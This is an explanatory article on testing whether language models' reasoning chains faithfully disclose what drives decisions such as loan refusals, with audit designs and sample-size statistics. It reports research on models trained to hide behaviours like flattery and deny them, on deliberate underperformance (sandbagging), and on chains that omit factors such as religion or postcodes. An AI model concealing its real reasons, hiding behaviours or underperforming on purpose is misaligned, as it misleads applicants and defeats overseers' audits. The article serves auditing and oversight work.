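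When the model had to pass the structure to a program that calculated the answer, most of the drops shrank to less than three percentage points. This result is partly true by definition, since the model only had to copy the structure correctly, but that is also the advantage of the design.

Training on pairs of responses, one that followed an edit to the written steps and one that ignored it, had mixed results. The share of Qwen3-8B's chemistry grades that matched the steps both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, this share went from 31% to 29%, even though accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and agreement with the model's own checklists rose from 72% to 93%. A vendor could therefore report large gains in accuracy and consistency for a model that responds to corrections no better than before.

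### What solvers and records leave unproved

A solver shows that a decision follows from the facts and rules it received, but not that the model extracted those facts fairly. Suppose a postcode leads the model to read an unclear payslip as $3,000 a month instead of $4,000. Payments of $1,500 then become 50% of income instead of 37.5%, and the solver refuses the loan. The postcode has changed the outcome through a written step that the decision depends on.

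But this bias is easier to find than one hidden in prose, because the lender can change the postcode, run the extraction again and compare the two numbers.

More detailed records could help reviewers find other gaps. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard record with separate fields for a claim, its evidence, the tests it passed or failed, any missing evidence and the verdict. A system must write this record before it acts on a plan or stores a conclusion. In the paper's example, a rescue system predicts that a route through a flood will be safe, but its own measures indicate poor reliability. Because of this record, the system waits for a drone to take another look, then chooses a different branch of the route.

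A field for missing evidence could be useful to an auditor, who must keep evidence that contradicts a conclusion. Chang and Chang compare the record to a flight recorder and acknowledge that the record doesn't make the model more correct. They leave experimental evaluation to future work. In the payslip example, the record would show the $3,000 figure and the line it came from, but not why the model read the payslip that way.

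### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand, instead of using opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. A credit scorecard, for example, adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each factor and compares the total with a passing score. The list of points is a faithful explanation because it is the calculation itself, so any factor that counts, such as a postcode, appears on it.

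Even a simple scorecard that leaves out postcodes can include a factor that closely tracks them. Some interpretable models also combine factors, which can make it unclear which ones to name as the principal reasons for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues showed this with credit history and credit use.

A scorecard's main limitation is that it can use only what someone has turned into a number or category. Rudin argues that simple models often match complex ones on well-organized data, such as tables of past loans. Simple models are much less suited to doctors' notes, contracts or scans. If a hospital used a language model to turn those notes into scores, the decision would again depend on a translation that might be wrong or biased.

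A spreadsheet can apply the 40% cap in the loan case once a clerk has entered the three figures, so that decision doesn't need a language model. A surgical decision is much harder to reduce to a form, and a hospital that insisted on a fully readable model might have to leave out some of what its doctors know about the patient.

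## How much evidence would justify relying on a chain?

A lender knows what its decisions depend on if a solver calculates them, but it has to test an ordinary language model to find out. How much testing it needs depends on what it wants to claim. A clerk can confirm in a minute that the debts in a chain match the credit report, but showing that the chain omits nothing important might take thousands of tests and still leave some doubt. The table lists six claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

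| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are correct and sourced | Qualified people check a random sample of chains against the files | A step is false or has no source |
| The decision follows from the steps | People who see only the steps and the rules reach the same decision | The steps leave the decision open or support another one |
| The decision changes when a cited fact changes | Counterfactual edits, with the correct outcomes written down beforehand, and repeat runs of the unedited files | The decision stays the same when the edit should have changed it |
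| No material factor is missing | Edits to facts that the chain doesn't mention, hint tests and, where possible, internal examination | An unmentioned factor changes decisions more often than repeat runs do |
| All this holds on real cases and after updates | The same tests on randomly chosen real cases, repeated whenever the system changes | Failures appear in real files or after an update |
| Reviewers decide better with the chain than without it | A randomized trial in which some reviewers see only the answer | Reviewers do no better, or accept more wrong answers |

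The order isn't strict. An unfaithful chain can still help reviewers, so a successful trial with reviewers doesn't show that the chain is complete. No model gets every step right, so each claim needs a tolerable rate of failure.

People are needed even to check individual steps. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three OpenAI models judge other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the chain, the answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers had found 34 of the analyses incorrect, but the judges labelled only four of these incorrect and most of the others partially correct. In one case, all three judges accepted an explanation of a memory error that could not have happened. The researchers deliberately included a high share of cases that the judges got wrong,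 but the result is still a reason not to leave all the checking to a second model.

### Why completeness is the hardest to show

One counterexample can show that a chain left something out, but to show that it left nothing out, a tester would have to try everything that could have affected the decision. If the loan file has 31 lines, changing each line in turn could miss the effect of a postcode that matters only in combination with a short employment history. Testing combinations would mean checking 465 pairs and 4,495 groups of three. Other possible influences, such as the applicant's grammar or the order of the documents, aren't on any one line.

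Software can widen the search. The method in *Biases in the Blind Spot* has a language model read 30 applications and propose factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, it writes two versions of many applications, then looks for factors that shift approvals but are rarely cited in the chains. On synthetic loan applications, it found that a formal tone, which few lenders would have thought to test, raised the approval rates of two of seven models by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. But the method can't find a factor that the language model doesn't propose, and it found an effect of English proficiency in only four of five runs on the same model.

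Evidence that chains disclose one kind of factor may not carry over to another. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone who had tested only harmful hints would have concluded that the chains disclosed nearly everything.

### What other tests can add

Barez and colleagues think that detecting hidden shortcuts, like the lookup Claude 3.5 Haiku used for addition, requires access to a model's internal numbers, because the written steps can look perfectly consistent.

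But internal access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find what is hidden. For *AuditBench* (unrelated to the financial benchmark of that name), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which had another model write many passages for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The tools that used internal numbers did worse than the best tool, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might make better use of internal access.

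A blind auditing game measures how well auditors find faults. One team plants faults in some copies of a model, and another team looks for them without knowing which copies are faulty. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with conventional models that predict how patients will fare after a stroke. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as understating the risk for one group of patients, and mixed these with eight unaltered models. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and see the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 that the researchers could check did not hold up, mostly because the effects were real but very small. A program written to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

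A lender could check its testers by secretly instructing some copies of its model to refuse applicants from certain postcodes and give other reasons. If the testers missed a third of those copies, a clean result on the real model would mean much less. This kind of auditing game is no substitute for testing the real model, though. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. It involved only ten models and one team of auditors, who couldn't repeat it blind once they knew the answers, and the researchers concluded that it gave no quantitative guarantee.

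Tests for protected characteristics, such as sex, race and religion, cover a few factors that matter especially in law. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the researchers varied a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applications 3.7 percentage points more often when the sentence gave a minority religion. When the decision changed, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. A lender should run these tests early because it already knows what to look for. But a model that ignores any mention of race could still use postcodes that closely track it. In medicine, a patient's age or sex can be relevant to the diagnosis, so a changed answer isn't always a fault, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge about their own test.

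### A lender's test plan

Suppose a lender wants to copy its model's numbered reasons into adverse action notices. It needs evidence for every claim in the table except the one about reviewers, since the notice goes straight to the applicant. It could proceed like this:

1. Write down the claim, including the model version, the instructions and the type of loan it covers. Define a missing factor, for example as any unmentioned fact that would have turned the refusal into an approval if it had been different.
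2. Draw refused applications at random from the past year. Add separate samples of applicants close to the 40% limit and of groups with few applicants.
3. Have loan officers and fair lending specialists choose the edits, some to facts that the reasons cite and some to facts that they don't. Two experts independently write down the correct decision for each edited file and confirm that the file still makes sense.
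4. Run the original and edited versions of every file ten times each.
5. Before the first run, fix what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable.
6. Report the results for each group of applicants separately.
7. Repeat the tests with some new files and edits whenever the model, the instructions or the lending policy changes.

Shanklin and colleagues want anyone who measures faithfulness to justify three choices: which alternative cases to compare, what result counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. For this lender, the definition in the first step largely determines the second of these choices.

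An unchanged decision shouldn't count as a pass if the edit didn't apply to the file, for example because the software was meant to change a postcode and the file contained none. Xu and colleagues excluded such cases from their medical tests.

Running each version ten times keeps the lender from mistaking chance for a hidden factor. Suppose the lender counts a failure only if the model refuses the original file at least nine times out of ten, approves the edited version at least nine times out of ten, and never cites the edited fact. A model that decided by coin toss would meet the first two conditions for only about one file in 8,700.

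This strict rule would miss factors that influence decisions without determining them, like the 3.7-point effect of religion. To find those, the lender has to compare approval rates across many files. If it runs each version once and 10% of the pairs get different decisions, it needs about 570 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.7-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it tests 20 factors, it needs about 1,090 pairs for each, because that many comparisons require a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

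### What 300 clean tests would prove

Suppose the lender changes one unmentioned fact in each of 300 randomly chosen refusals and finds no undisclosed factor. The true rate of undisclosed factors may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of finding none in 300 tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when p is 1% and smaller when p is higher. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. When no test finds an undisclosed factor, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

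| Undisclosed factors found | 95% upper bound | People this could mean at 100,000 refusals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 30 tests | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 0 in 300 tests | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 300 tests | 1.6% | 1,600 |
| 0 in 3,000 tests | 0.1% | 100 |

After 300 clean tests, the true number of people who get a misleading notice could be zero, but the lender can't rule out 1,000 a year. It knows much less about small groups. If 30 of the 300 applicants were over 65, the upper bound on the rate of misleading notices for that group is 9.5%. The lender would need to test 300 older applicants to make the same claim about them.

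Requiring zero failures would also reject some good models. If the true failure rate were 0.2%, 300 tests would turn up at least one failure 45% of the time. The lender should decide in advance what it will do after a failure. It could fix the problem and draw a new sample, but it shouldn't rerun the old files until they pass.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Three edits to each of 100 files also make 300 tests, but a model that handles one edit to a file well will probably handle the others well too. Liu and Yang, who audited each stroke model three times, adjusted for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per model and ρ is the correlation between them. With three edits per file and a correlation of 0.5, the lender's 300 tests count as 150 independent ones, and the upper bound doubles to 2%. If every test is clean, the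 lender has no failures from which to estimate the correlation, so the cautious assumption is that the three edits to each file count as one test, which raises the bound to about 3%.

The bound also covers only the kinds of factor that the lender tested. The lender can generalize from the 300 refusals to the rest because it drew them at random, but it can't draw factors at random because nobody has a list of everything that might influence the model. If all 300 tests changed the postcode, the 1% bound applies only to postcodes, and the tests put no limit on how many refusals depended on the applicant's grammar. If the lender splits the tests evenly among ten kinds of factor, each kind gets 30 tests and an upper bound of 9.5%.

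Grading mistakes weaken the result further. If the software that checks the notices misses a fifth of all omissions, the bound for 300 clean tests rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

### How to report the evidence

Barez and colleagues want researchers to publish faithfulness tests alongside any claim that a chain explains a model. They leave open which tests to require and what results would be good enough. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainability research, recommends several complementary tests suited to the explanation's stated purpose. The lender's plan is consistent with both proposals, but neither specifies how many files to test.

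Li and colleagues propose a more specific format, which they call a licensing statement. It identifies the property someone is claiming and the text they examined. It marks each link between the model's computation, the chain, the answer and the reviewer as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if the evidence supports every link it needs, conditionally licensed if some of those links are only assumed, and not licensed if any of them is unsupported.

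If none of its tests found a problem, the lender could report evidence that its decisions respond to the cited facts and that postcodes rarely decide a case without appearing in the notice. It would have to state that it is assuming, without having tested, that no other kind of factor decides cases without appearing there. Using the reasons in notices would then be justified only if that assumption holds. This describes the evidence fairly, but an applicant refused because of an untested factor would still get a misleading notice.

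These labels don't show how strong the evidence is. In Li and colleagues' example, a university wants to know when a false appeal to authority has swayed an AI tutor's answer. A monitoring model classified all 22 test cases correctly, so they mark that link as supported. But with 22 cases, the model's true accuracy could be as low as 84.6%. A rule that looked only at the tutor's final answer did equally well, so the test doesn't show that the chain helped. The full statement includes both facts, but a reader who saw only the label would miss them.

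Industries such as nuclear power and aerospace use a broader document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers start a safety case when development begins and revise it until they retire the system.

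The lender's plan could supply evidence for a similar document, often called an assurance case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends that such a case identify the exact version of the system, the conditions the claim covers and the changes that call for new tests. It also warns against combining pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if one language model both proposes the factors to test and judges whether the notices disclose them, a single blind spot could affect both tasks.

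Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for arguing that a model is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. In their view, an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and testing is only part of the case for its safety. The lender could apply the same principle by deleting the postcode before the model reads the file. That would protect applicants better than 300 clean tests, if the address doesn't also appear on a bank statement.

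They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality for approving what the developer has already decided. The lender's plan would become a formality too if managers could relax the thresholds after seeing the results.

### When the chain only helps someone check an answer

A doctor who uses a chain only to check a stroke-risk score needs evidence for only some of the six claims: that the steps are correct, that the score follows from them, and that doctors make better decisions with the chain than without it. For a decision such as whether to operate, the hospital also needs the tests for undisclosed factors.

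The chain still has to include the facts that matter for the patient. Jiang and colleagues recommend scoring completeness separately from correctness and capping the score of any response that omits something critical for safety, so that many true but minor points can't make up for a missing warning.

A hospital that has people or models grade its reasoning chains should check that the graders agree more often than they would by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of chains at random will agree 82% of the time. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 AI judges in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

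A trial with doctors would have to include many wrong answers. Suppose doctors who see only the model's answer reject 65% of its mistakes, and the hospital hopes showing doctors the chain will raise this to 75%. The trial would need about 330 decisions about wrong answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and more if each doctor makes several of them. If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, each group would need about 3,300 cases. Including extra mistakes could shorten the trial but would make it less like ordinary work.

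### Who can test a hidden chain?

The lender's plan tests only the reasons in the notice, so it doesn't require the raw chain. Liu and Yang's results suggest that outside access can reveal much about a model, at least with conventional models. GPT-6 Astra found nearly every planted flaw from predictions alone, and its descriptions of two neural networks were hardly more accurate when it could also see their internal weights.

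If the lender finds a missing factor, however, it can't tell whether the model left it out of the raw chain or only out of the final reasons. A provider's summary of the chain may not help, because Li and colleagues point out that summarizing can remove hesitation and self-correction and make a chain seem more coherent than it was.

Only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can check the raw chain. Providers have an interest in good results, so tests by an independent auditor or a bank regulator would be more convincing. A confidentiality agreement could protect the provider's secrets. A lender could instead run an open model on its own computers, which would give it the raw chain and the model's internal numbers and let it decide when to update the model.

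A lender that rents a model needs a contract that guarantees a fixed model version and enough notice to repeat the tests before any change. Testing two versions of each of 300 files, ten times per version, takes 6,000 runs, which software can do quickly. The experts will need longer to prepare new edits and check the results.
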